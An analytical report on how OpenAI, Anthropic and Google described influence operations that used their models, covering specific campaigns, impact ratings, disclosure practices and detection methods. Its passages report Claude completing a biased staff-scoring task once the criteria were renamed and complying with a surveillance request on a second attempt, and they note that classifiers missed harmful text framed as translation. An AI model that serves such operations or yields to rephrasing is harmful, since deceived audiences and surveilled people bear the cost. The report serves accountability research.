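OpenAI's October report also covered an Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, that relied on ChatGPT much more for its public writing. Its operators used the model to improve long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to draft emails pitching them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. It thought the operators were probably a firm working for hire but could not identify them.

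The total overstates how many times the operators persuaded an editor, because it includes republished articles. One of the invented journalists also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without review. Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a better example of a real placement. Huo cited an NBC News finding that the site had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. According to Antoniuk, one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure does not show how many people read the Iranian articles.

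The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The comparison is useful because the operators and the model were the same, and only the way the material reached the public differed.

Bogus Bylines is a partial exception to Nimmo's point that AI doesn't help operators with distribution, because editors are more likely to accept an article in good English. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that an Iranian operation like this would have struggled a lot more with the writing a few years ago.

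Two operations in the February 2026 report also did better with articles than with social media. In one, which OpenAI called "Trolling Stone", users in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Their Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional Argentine news sites appear to have published some of their articles. In the other, "No Bell", a user probably based in Russia wrote for African news sites as "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. The operation's most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers.

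### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute tried to draw on other people's authority. Its website presents it as an "expert community" based in Israel and publishes a "sovereignty index" that portrays Russia favourably. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that the company had banned accounts, very likely in Russia, whose users promoted the institute on five social media platforms.

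OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, wrote that all 34 carried the wrong author's name, but OpenAI said this only of some. OpenAI thought the wrong names helped hide where the articles came from. At least one wrong name looks more like a mistake. The site credited a Migration Policy Institute paper, whose real authors include Kate Hooper, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. After OpenAI's report, the site changed the name to Hooper.

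The list of experts included Francis Fukuyama, Noam Chomsky, and two scholars who had died before the institute was founded. It also included at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of the three had heard of the institute.

The users had ChatGPT write posts promoting the website's articles, but not the articles themselves. They also told it to remove any sign that the authors were Russian. But a sign remained on the website, where one article called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, which suggests a literal machine translation.

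Most of the posts got few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the whole campaign at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI considered the institute more significant than the audience reached so far, because the operators could build on it later. That may be so, but fake endorsements quickly lose their value once reporters contact the supposed endorsers. UNICEF has denied the website's claim that it is a partner of the institute.

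The institute rejects the accusation, arguing that others' use of its publications does not prove that it cooperates with them. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not establish how they were connected to the users in Russia.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

An operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food" came close to a test of what makes a post popular. Its accounts were linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user once asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared connection to Rybar. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

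The account with the most-viewed tweet had more than 600,000 followers, and the account with the least-viewed one had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

The comparison shows that AI-written text need not stop someone with a large following from being widely read. It can't show whether human-written tweets would have done better, because ChatGPT wrote all six. It also wasn't a controlled experiment, since the tweets were worded differently and weren't randomly assigned to the accounts. Follower counts don't explain the whole gap in views. The larger account had more than 700 times as many followers, but its tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views.

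The same user asked ChatGPT to help with sales documents for work in Africa, including a proposal for an election interference team. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans, so they may never have been carried out.

### A radio station and four news desks

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily material for the radio station Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company, had created the station in 2017. Most of the material Anthropic sampled praised the government and Wagner, and attacked France and the opposition. It read as if local journalists had written it.

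The user also had Claude help manage staff. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored employees' articles, and recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user gave the criteria neutral names but continued to use them. The operators also tracked opposition politicians and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents.

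Anthropic linked the user to Politology, and good outside evidence supports the link. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) traced invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, at a little over €20 a month each, to Politology's coordinator in the country. Radio Lengo Songo also appears in the network's leaked budget documents. Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, so the two accounts are not fully independent. When All Eyes on Wagner approached OpenAI, the company found and suspended related ChatGPT accounts. Their users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews, which many honest organisations also do.

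The four users in Anthropic's Russian state-media case produced material for even larger outlets. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated the stories, which made them look independently confirmed. This person also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and for a Telegram channel that posed as independent. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster used Claude for screen captions and voiceover scripts, and at least one piece aired.

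Anthropic wrote that the operations in its influence cases reached the most real people when state media distributed the material. The evidence is mostly the size of the outlets. One of the individual items Anthropic could match was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and the company could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

### Comparing the ratings

The table gives the companies' ratings for the operations in this section and for the rest of Anthropic's nine cases.

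| Operation | Rated by | Category | Evidence of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | OpenAI | Five | Press coverage in Peru and Poland, and a politician's reaction |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | OpenAI | Four | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | OpenAI | Two | Few likes, views or replies |
| Trolling Stone | OpenAI | Four (low end) | Articles on regional Argentine news sites |
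| No Bell | OpenAI | Four (low end) | Articles on African news sites |
| Fish Food | OpenAI | Three (top end) | Accounts with large followings on X and Telegram |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Three (low end) | Several platforms, some signs of a real audience |
| Central African radio | Anthropic | Four | Daily broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| Russian state media | Anthropic | None given | Publication and broadcast by Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT |
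| Iranian state bodies | Anthropic | Three | Sympathetic channels on Iranian and other platforms |
| Bangladesh | Anthropic | Three | Matching videos on three platforms, no wider audience found |
| United Arab Emirates | Anthropic | Three | Activity on several platforms |
| LKM Company | Anthropic | Two | Its own websites and X accounts |
| Malaysia | Anthropic | Two | Several platforms, no breakout |
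| MEK | Anthropic | Two | Its own media and amplifier accounts |
| Kenya | Anthropic | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |

Anthropic rated the Bangladesh operation a Three, which is too high under Nimmo's definitions. That rating is also inconsistent with the Two Anthropic gave the Malaysia operation, which was likewise on several platforms without a wider audience. Anthropic justified its rating of the Emirati operation by citing activity on several platforms, but that would also support only a Two.

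Radio Lengo Songo is a harder case because it was part of the operation, and a breakout happens when outsiders pick up a message. Anthropic treated the MEK's own television and radio outlets as the network's distribution and rated that operation a Two. By the same reasoning, the Central African case deserves its Four only if independent news outlets carried the material. Some may have, but All Eyes on Wagner published a list of articles that Politology had paid media to run. One of the Iranian groups also paid for campaigns on more than 100 channels, so channels that carried its content may have done so because they were paid.

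Anthropic rated eight operations and put four of them above Category Two. On a strict reading, only the Central African and Iranian operations might belong there.

OpenAI's ratings are more consistent, but its scale ranks operations by the kind of outlet that carried their content rather than by how many people they reached. Trolling Stone is in a higher category than Fish Food because a few regional news sites ran its articles, even though one Fish Food tweet may well have reached more people than all of those articles together.

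According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI concluded from the 30 influence operations it had exposed that operations that got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. If reach means a high rating on the scale, this finding is partly true by definition, because appearing in mainstream media qualifies an operation for Category Four. The comparison between the Iranian articles and comments has the same problem, although the comments' low engagement is separate evidence that they failed.

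### What the bans left in place

These operations reached audiences through editors, popular X accounts, a radio frequency and state broadcasters, none of which an AI company controls. The X accounts in Fish Food sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not written, so they could continue without ChatGPT. Radio Lengo Songo had its own staff. RT and Sputnik had newsrooms long before Claude existed, and lost at most a fast and cheap way to edit copy. Anthropic believes Claude let individual employees produce far more than they could have alone, so the bans may have reduced how much they wrote, but not how many people could see or hear it.

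Bogus Bylines probably had more to lose from the ban, because it needed publishable English for every article. Its latest known article dates from the month of OpenAI's report, so it seems to have placed articles until about the time of the ban. The ban could not remove what editors had already published. Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages. The Daily Kos posts were still up when Huo reported on them, even though the site's rules forbid users to pretend to be someone else.

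The Burke Institute's website also stayed online and kept publishing, according to Brandt. However, Meta used information from OpenAI to disrupt related activity on Facebook and Instagram. This went further than OpenAI's ban, which had only stopped the operators from writing new promotional posts with ChatGPT. Meta found that the operators had also tried to put fake papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites.

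Dark Clark's operators lost a tool they used mostly for paperwork, and they can presumably write their own reports. Publicity could hurt them more, because the centre's researchers can now find out who was paying them. If the researchers resign, the operators will have to recruit new staff under another false name.

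## The June 2026 data-centre report: how far a company's own account can be trusted

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI published a threat report about two operations that had almost no audience. Both probably came from China. One criticised American data centres, which OpenAI needs to train and run its models. The other criticised US tariffs and seemed to be linked to accounts spreading claims about OpenAI. Both operations concerned OpenAI's own interests, so the report is a good test of how far readers can trust a provider's description of the people it bans.

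### Two campaigns from China

The first campaign, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Its operators wrote to ChatGPT in simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They asked for short English comments and for comic strips, some of which drew on a regional newspaper's genuine reporting about electricity capacity prices. Probably fake accounts on X posted the results, along with links to real news stories. The requests ran from late 2025 to early 2026, according to midian182's TechSpot article *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign*.

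The same users also targeted Chinese people abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, the dissident earlier attacked by the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, but it refused to write personal attacks. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and wrote messages meant to get a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about American failings.

OpenAI thought the users were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. OpenAI had unusually direct evidence of how the team worked, because the users had ChatGPT edit their work reports and uploaded a document about their strategy.

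The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and political cartoons that accused the United States of trying to dominate world technology. The users told ChatGPT to draw only President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also generated Chinese-language comments on other subjects, some antisemitic. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed the users.

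OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. The rating comes at the end of its description of Tech and Tariffs, and OpenAI did not rate the data-centre campaign separately. Earlier in the report, OpenAI wrote that content from the data-centre campaign had appeared on "multiple social media platforms", which would make that campaign Category Two under Nimmo's definitions. The audience was tiny in either case. But OpenAI did not say how many accounts it banned, how many posts it found or how many views they got, so readers cannot check its description of "little or no observable engagement".

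An OpenAI official told reporters that this appeared to be the first China-linked operation the company had seen using its models in the data-centre debate, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

OpenAI found it "ironic" that both campaigns had used American AI to write about American AI, and said it could not determine why. Its February report had described Chinese teams that relied on local models. The operators may have wanted better English or better cartoons, or they may have been used to ChatGPT. OpenAI also has a skewed view of operators' preferences because it sees only those who use ChatGPT. Any Chinese teams that used local models to criticise data centres would not have appeared among its users.

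### The accounts that attacked OpenAI

In late 2025, OpenAI noticed a group of X accounts whose owners claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that this had harmed their lives. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false". None of these accounts seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to connect them to Tech and Tariffs by their behaviour on X.

Some of them had reposted a message that ChatGPT wrote for Tech and Tariffs. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them without prompting from OpenAI.

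This is good evidence that the accounts were fake, and X's separate decision supports that conclusion. It is weaker evidence that one organisation ran them all, because a seller of fake engagement can use the same accounts for several customers. OpenAI is also the only source for its statement that no data had leaked. It is in the best position to know, but it would lose the most if the claims of a leak were true.

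To explain the motive, OpenAI pointed to a 2022 campaign in which the Spamouflage network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, a rare-earths company that planned a processing plant in Texas. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant had both concluded that the campaign aimed to protect China's position in the rare-earths market. The parallel makes it plausible that Chinese operators would attack an American AI company, but it does not show that these operators acted on anyone's orders.

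### The charge of self-interest

OpenAI published its findings during a fierce argument over data centres. Local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of American projects, together worth more than $150 billion, in 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). The Next Web called the report's timing "convenient for OpenAI", which was pushing for rapid construction and presenting it as a matter of competition with China.

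Some investors and politicians were already claiming that China was behind the opposition. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reported that Kevin O'Leary, a television investor with a large data-centre project in Utah, had accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. O'Leary had linked one of them to millions of dollars in Chinese money, but it had taken in about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in other years.

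The claim had also reached Congress. According to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, the chairman of the House energy committee asked for a briefing on Chinese influence the week before OpenAI's report, and Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for an investigation on the day it came out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the report echoed what others in the technology industry had been saying. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the report to fuel such claims further. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* raised the worry that people would use the report to dismiss communities with real concerns about power and land.

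OpenAI had anticipated some of this. It described the argument over data centres as "a legitimate debate" and wrote that the operators were exploiting "existing public concerns". Nimmo told reporters that the debate had existed before the operation and that OpenAI saw no sign the operators had succeeded. A Gallup survey cited by Michigan Public supports the first point, with 71% of Americans opposed to data centres in their own communities. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, openly acknowledged the hostility that August, while the company was expanding its Stargate data-centre programme.

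OpenAI stressed that the campaign had failed and that the opposition to data centres was sincere. A company trying to discredit its opponents would be unlikely to do that, which is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI invented or inflated the operation. It does less to explain why OpenAI chose to publish this case. OpenAI's reports of August and October 2026 also covered only one or two operations each, but those operations had reached at least Category Three. OpenAI wrote that the data-centre campaign mattered because of what it targeted, and called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". Someone who opposes a data centre near their home might disagree, and OpenAI could have described a few fake accounts without making that argument.

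The report also contains no evidence for the most serious accusation, that China pays American activists. OpenAI found people in China writing posts under false identities, but it did not report any money going to local groups.

Some readers overlooked these distinctions. In a policy brief of 15 June, FDD (2026) wrote that the operation showed "Beijing" testing narratives against AI infrastructure. OpenAI had attributed it to "PRC-origin influence operators", probably a contractor for provincial governments in one case and people of unknown affiliation in the other. Even Gizmodo, which was sceptical of how Republicans might use the report, called the operators "State-backed Chinese hackers", although OpenAI had not described any hacking.

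A year earlier, in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender had criticised an NPR story about OpenAI's June 2025 report because the story's only sources were OpenAI's own documents and one of its employees. She argued that by casting China as the enemy, OpenAI was helping its own lobbying against regulation and distracting people from its role in supplying the tool. The companies' choice of cases partly weakens this argument, since OpenAI has also exposed an Israeli firm and Anthropic an operation that it linked to Emirati officials, and neither country is an American adversary. But Bender's point about sources still applies to any coverage that only repeats what a company has published.

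### What outside researchers found

In 2026, NPR asked an outside expert, Darren Linvill of Clemson University, about the data-centre theory. He said "We haven't found much", and added that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres. But Linvill did not dismiss OpenAI's findings. In News Times' *China linked influence operations tap US divisions on AI* (2026), he said he expected to see more Chinese operations.

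Graphika, which had followed the data-centre debate on several platforms for a year, told WIRED that it had not yet seen an organised or large foreign campaign, with two possible exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money. Graphika concluded that Americans were leading the conversation.

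These findings fit OpenAI's description of a small failure, but they don't confirm it. WIRED named Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok among the platforms that Graphika had followed, while OpenAI found the posts on X. An operation with so little engagement would also be easy to miss.

OpenAI could have made its findings easier to check by naming the Chinese company. Reporters could then have asked the company for comment, as they did with BBS in Istanbul, and researchers could have looked for its government contracts. OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave the name out, such as doubts about the identification or fear of a lawsuit, but it didn't give any.

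### What the companies disclose

The three providers that have reported most on influence operations differ a good deal in what they publish. The table compares the June report with Anthropic's September 2026 report and two Google reports.

| | Selection of cases | Banned accounts | Indicators | Method of discovery | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Two campaigns from China on related themes | No number | Hashtags and screenshots, no list | No explanation | Category One, without figures for posts or views |
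| Anthropic, September 2026 | The "most notable and novel" activity | A number in eight of nine cases | Lists in most cases, some of them partial | A brief explanation in each case | Breakout ratings in eight of nine cases |
| Google, February and May 2026 | A general summary, plus one named campaign in May | No number | None for influence operations | No explanation for the Gemini users | No published Gemini content found |

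Anthropic gave the most detail. The eight account counts it published add up to 41, but 29 of those accounts belonged to one operator in Bangladesh. LKM Company had a single account and published almost 9,000 articles. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to the size of an operation, and readers also need to know how much the operators produced. Anthropic left some indicators out of the report, printing a sample of LKM's fake newspapers and saying that the full list was available separately.

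Anthropic was also fairly open about its own failures. In one surveillance case in the same report, Claude refused a request but complied when the user asked again. In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Such admissions make the rest of a report more believable, because a company has little reason to make them up.

The June 2026 report doesn't give the number of banned accounts, though OpenAI has disclosed more at other times. A November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited OpenAI's threat reports with naming specific groups and giving numbers of banned accounts.

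Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a series with editions in February, May, September and November. The February edition is mostly about hacking and has only a short passage on "information operations", Google's term for influence operations. Google wrote that operators had used its Gemini model for research, translation, articles and code, and that people from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were making propaganda for the internet and printed posters. Google said it had disabled the operators' "assets", but it did not say how many or name any operation.

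Google also wrote that it had found none of the Gemini content "in the wild". The operators may not have published it, or Google may have failed to find it. OpenAI and Anthropic have often matched their models' output to public posts, and Google, which owns YouTube and a search engine, should be well placed to do the same. Readers can't tell which is more likely without knowing how hard Google's investigators looked.

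In May, the Google Threat Intelligence Group repeated most of this and added that operators seemed to be getting better at building their own tools. It also named one campaign, Operation Overload, a pro-Russian effort that had attached a false montage to a real news video and apparently used a cloned voice to impersonate the journalist. Google found this by monitoring the open internet and did not say that Gemini had made the voice. The executive summary is more alarming than the section itself. It refers to "the fabrication of digital consensus" through synthetic media "at scale", but the section describes a few altered videos and no "breakthrough capabilities".

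Meta and Microsoft are harder to compare because their best-known work on influence operations covers a different stage of those operations. Meta issued quarterly reports that covered influence operations on its platforms, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Meta can count an operation's accounts and followers on Facebook and Instagram, as it did for Stop News, but those counts don't show who uses its AI models. When Microsoft exposed STORM-2035 in 2024, it described the operation's websites and did not list accounts banned from a Microsoft model.

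Other developers seem to publish less. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and research groups, rated how well providers report incidents and disclose breaches of their policies. It gave the leading companies "Moderate" and the rest of the field "Limited". xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba offer hosted models, but none has a well-known series of reports on influence operations. They may quietly ban the people running these operations, privately share what they learn, or not look for them.

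Private sharing may account for some of the silence. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, wrote that information-sharing between developers and others is "heavily trust-dependent". OpenAI passed on a tip about the Kenyan operator, and a company might also pass on tips that it would not want to publish. The public would usually never hear of them.

### What readers still can't know

All these reports cover only the cases their publishers selected, which is reasonable, since few people would read a report on hundreds of dull operations. But nobody can use the published cases to work out which countries run the most operations or how often operations fail. If OpenAI had published a report on domestic American operations in June 2026, the public might have formed a different idea of who was trying to sway the data-centre debate.

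Readers could judge a list of successes better if they also knew how many accounts the investigators examined, how many they cleared, and how many they banned but left out of the report. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publishes the total number of accounts it bans for breaking its usage policy and the number of appeals it handles. But those totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many people Anthropic banned for running influence operations or how many of those bans were mistakes.

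OpenAI could ban someone by mistake. Many people in China dislike American tariffs, and one of them might use a VPN to ask ChatGPT for a cartoon of Trump. That person would look a lot like a member of Tech and Tariffs until an investigator checked where the cartoon went. OpenAI had stronger evidence against Tech and Tariffs, including the fake accounts and the phrase "water army". But readers see only the cases the company was confident enough to publish. Someone it banned by mistake would not appear in the report, and might find it hard to prove their innocence without seeing the evidence.

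The strongest evidence is usually private. OpenAI attributed the data-centre campaign to a government contractor partly because of documents that only OpenAI and the users have seen. It can't simply publish them all, because they may contain personal information. Bender also objected that OpenAI can search its users' conversations without a warrant, and publishing more of those conversations to prove its case would intrude on users even further.

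### Confirmation, correction and requests for more

Outsiders have been most successful at checking the public parts of an operation, such as the faked partnership notices that had inflated Stop News's rating and the Burke Institute's list of experts. Attribution is harder for them to check, though invoices helped All Eyes on Wagner do so in the Central African case.

A company's private data can also support an outside investigation. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf and had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic linked the work to a surveillance vendor called S2T. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T product based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files, and the product's features closely matched what Anthropic saw. The journalists and the company had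 different kinds of evidence, so their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two news stories based on the same threat report.

Researchers have asked for more independent evidence of this kind. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) drew on interviews with practitioners to study how public information can be used to detect AI systems that escape human control. It recommended reading AI companies' safety disclosures as critically as any other interested party's account of itself, even when the information is accurate, and treating reports as preliminary until someone corroborates them. The Partnership on AI wants providers to disclose policy violations and support research on how their models affect society.

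OpenAI could easily provide some of the missing information, such as the number of accounts banned, posts found and bans reversed on appeal, without exposing anybody's conversations. It could also let an outside researcher examine the private documents under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether the documents supported its attribution. Such a review would have been especially useful in June 2026, when critics had an obvious reason to doubt the company and nobody outside it could check who the operators worked for.

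## How the operations were found

In September 2026, Anthropic said what led to each of its nine influence cases. Two began with tips from outsiders, two with "internal detections" and five with the company's own investigations. OpenAI has given this information for only some of its cases.

| Operation | Provider | Stated starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Central African radio | Anthropic | Tip from the INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner project |
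| Kenya | Anthropic | Tip from OpenAI |
| Malaysia | Anthropic | Internal detections |
| Russian state media | Anthropic | Internal detections |
| LKM Company | Anthropic | Ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region |
| Iranian state bodies | Anthropic | Internal investigations |
| Bangladesh | Anthropic | Internal investigations |
| MEK | Anthropic | Internal investigations |
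| United Arab Emirates | Anthropic | Internal investigations |
| Stop News, 2024 | OpenAI | Indicators in Meta's threat report |
| STORM-2035, 2024 | OpenAI | Microsoft's report on the operation's websites |
| No Bell | OpenAI | Lead from Meta |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Investigation into AI-generated social media posts |
| Trolling Stone | OpenAI | None given |
| Fish Food | OpenAI | None given |
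| Chinese "cyber special operations" | OpenAI | None given |
| June 2026 campaigns | OpenAI | None given |

Anthropic does not explain how a detection differs from an investigation. A detection is probably an automatic alert, and an investigation is probably a search by a person. But that person may have started from an alert, a news story or an older case, so the table can't show how much Anthropic's software contributed to finding the operations.

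In four cases, OpenAI said what prompted its investigation, and in three of them it was information from Meta or Microsoft. That count probably overstates how much OpenAI depends on other companies, because it has a reason to credit partners publicly but little reason to describe its own detection systems.

### No Bell: a lead from Meta

OpenAI began investigating the user who wrote as "Dr Manuel Godsin" after a lead from Meta, which banned Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. A few of the Pages listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally named "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably acquired it from someone with no interest in Kenyan politics.

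OpenAI could see details in the user's prompts that the Pages did not reveal. The user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in edits and feedback in Russian that they said came from their manager. They also told ChatGPT that one article, which argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

OpenAI also matched the user's longer articles to African news sites. Its investigators then checked Godsin's supposed career in ways that any journalist could have. They searched a Norwegian research database and the University of Bergen's library and found nothing. They also discovered that the photograph some websites used for Godsin had appeared on an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

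OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that "no one entity has a monopoly on detection". Without Meta's lead, OpenAI would have had to notice one account that wrote opinion articles about African politics, as many students and columnists do. The user had also asked for image prompts for Google's Gemini, so Google may have held part of the evidence too.

### Trolling Stone: one campaign, several countries

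Trolling Stone's users were much further apart. OpenAI thought some were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and others probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, whom OpenAI linked to a for-hire business, wrote prompts in English, while the others mostly used Russian. They all generated text in Argentine Spanish defending Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina.

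This alone doesn't prove coordination, because Rudnev may have real supporters in several countries. But some of the users wrote articles for Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and others wrote the comments underneath. All six Pages were registered on 14 and 15 October 2025. Facebook listed administrators of four of them in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, where OpenAI had also located ChatGPT users.

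The users also discussed their orders with ChatGPT. The one in Pakistan asked for help with instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. The posting quota suggests that the users were not independent supporters of Rudnev, who would have no reason to set quotas for each other.

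The operation's name comes from its complaints about the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". Fake accounts posted these complaints under the magazine's posts about music. Some mentioned an article that supposedly refuted the magazine. The article carried the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, but only OpenAI could have known that a Russian-speaking user had edited it with ChatGPT on 26 October, the day before it was published.

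### Alerts, accounts, language and matching text

A classifier is a program that scores text for signs of a particular kind of misuse. It can check far more conversations than a human team could read, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the company's classifiers sometimes missed harmful text when the user had only asked Claude to translate it. That would be a serious gap in detecting influence operations, since Stop News and Trolling Stone both relied heavily on translation. The classifiers also sometimes wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, harmless programming questions and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic may well have fixed these errors since then.

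Investigators can also look for links between accounts. In a hacking case from OpenAI's October 2025 report, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. This is a strong link because few people share an email address. Shared content is weaker evidence because anyone can copy it. Accounts from the operations "Tech and Tariffs" and "Nine—emdash Line" had both posted images depicting the Philippine president taking drugs, but OpenAI did not think this was enough to establish a connection.

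Language and working hours can suggest where users are. In February 2026, OpenAI described users who wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy to American officials and policy analysts. They wrote prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China, rather than the traditional characters typical of Hong Kong, and mostly worked during mainland business hours. The characters are some evidence that the users were on the mainland. The hours make it less likely that they were in Europe or America, but don't help distinguish the mainland from Hong Kong, which is in the same time zone.

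Investigators can also search the internet for text the model produced. OpenAI found exact matches for many of Fish Food's comments on X and Telegram. One ChatGPT user had generated a set of four Telegram posts in which two accounts quoted the other two, so readers might have thought that four people were reacting to the news and to each other.

A match is good evidence that an account published the model's text, but it doesn't show who controls the account. OpenAI could not establish how Fish Food's text got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts that posted it. Matching also works less well when operators rewrite the text or publish it in private groups.

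### Iranian users who named their employers

Some users tell the model who they work for. In Anthropic's Iranian case, GTG-34001, the users of the three accounts hid their locations from Anthropic's systems but repeatedly mentioned their cities, institutions and jobs to Claude.

Anthropic linked each account to a different state institution. The first was the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry and has attachés abroad. The second was the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third was the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

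The users had Claude do a lot of office work. For the culture organization, Claude produced branded documents, including a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The Mashhad group ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or "Catapult", where dozens of activists republished the security services' public reports under personas with no apparent connection to those services. The user at Bina wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the operation also attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including Brookings and RAND.

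People can lie to a chatbot about their jobs, but Anthropic had other evidence of who the users worked for. Documents had the institutions' names in their footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of several people involved. For Bina, Anthropic also had technical data from the account. An invented employer would be unlikely to match all of this evidence.

Operators who talk this freely are the easiest to identify, so they are probably overrepresented in the published cases. The Kenyan operator didn't name an employer, and Anthropic never identified them.

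### Why most alarms would be false

Very few of a chatbot's users are running influence operations, so even an accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a provider has a billion users and 10,000 of them are operators. Its classifier catches 99% of the operators and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. The share of flagged users who really are operators is:

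$$\frac{0.99 \times 10{,}000}{0.99 \times 10{,}000 + 0.001 \times 999{,}990{,}000} = \frac{9{,}900}{1{,}009{,}890} \approx 1\%$$

The classifier flags 9,900 operators but also about a million innocent people. If the provider banned everyone flagged, about 99% of the bans would be mistakes.

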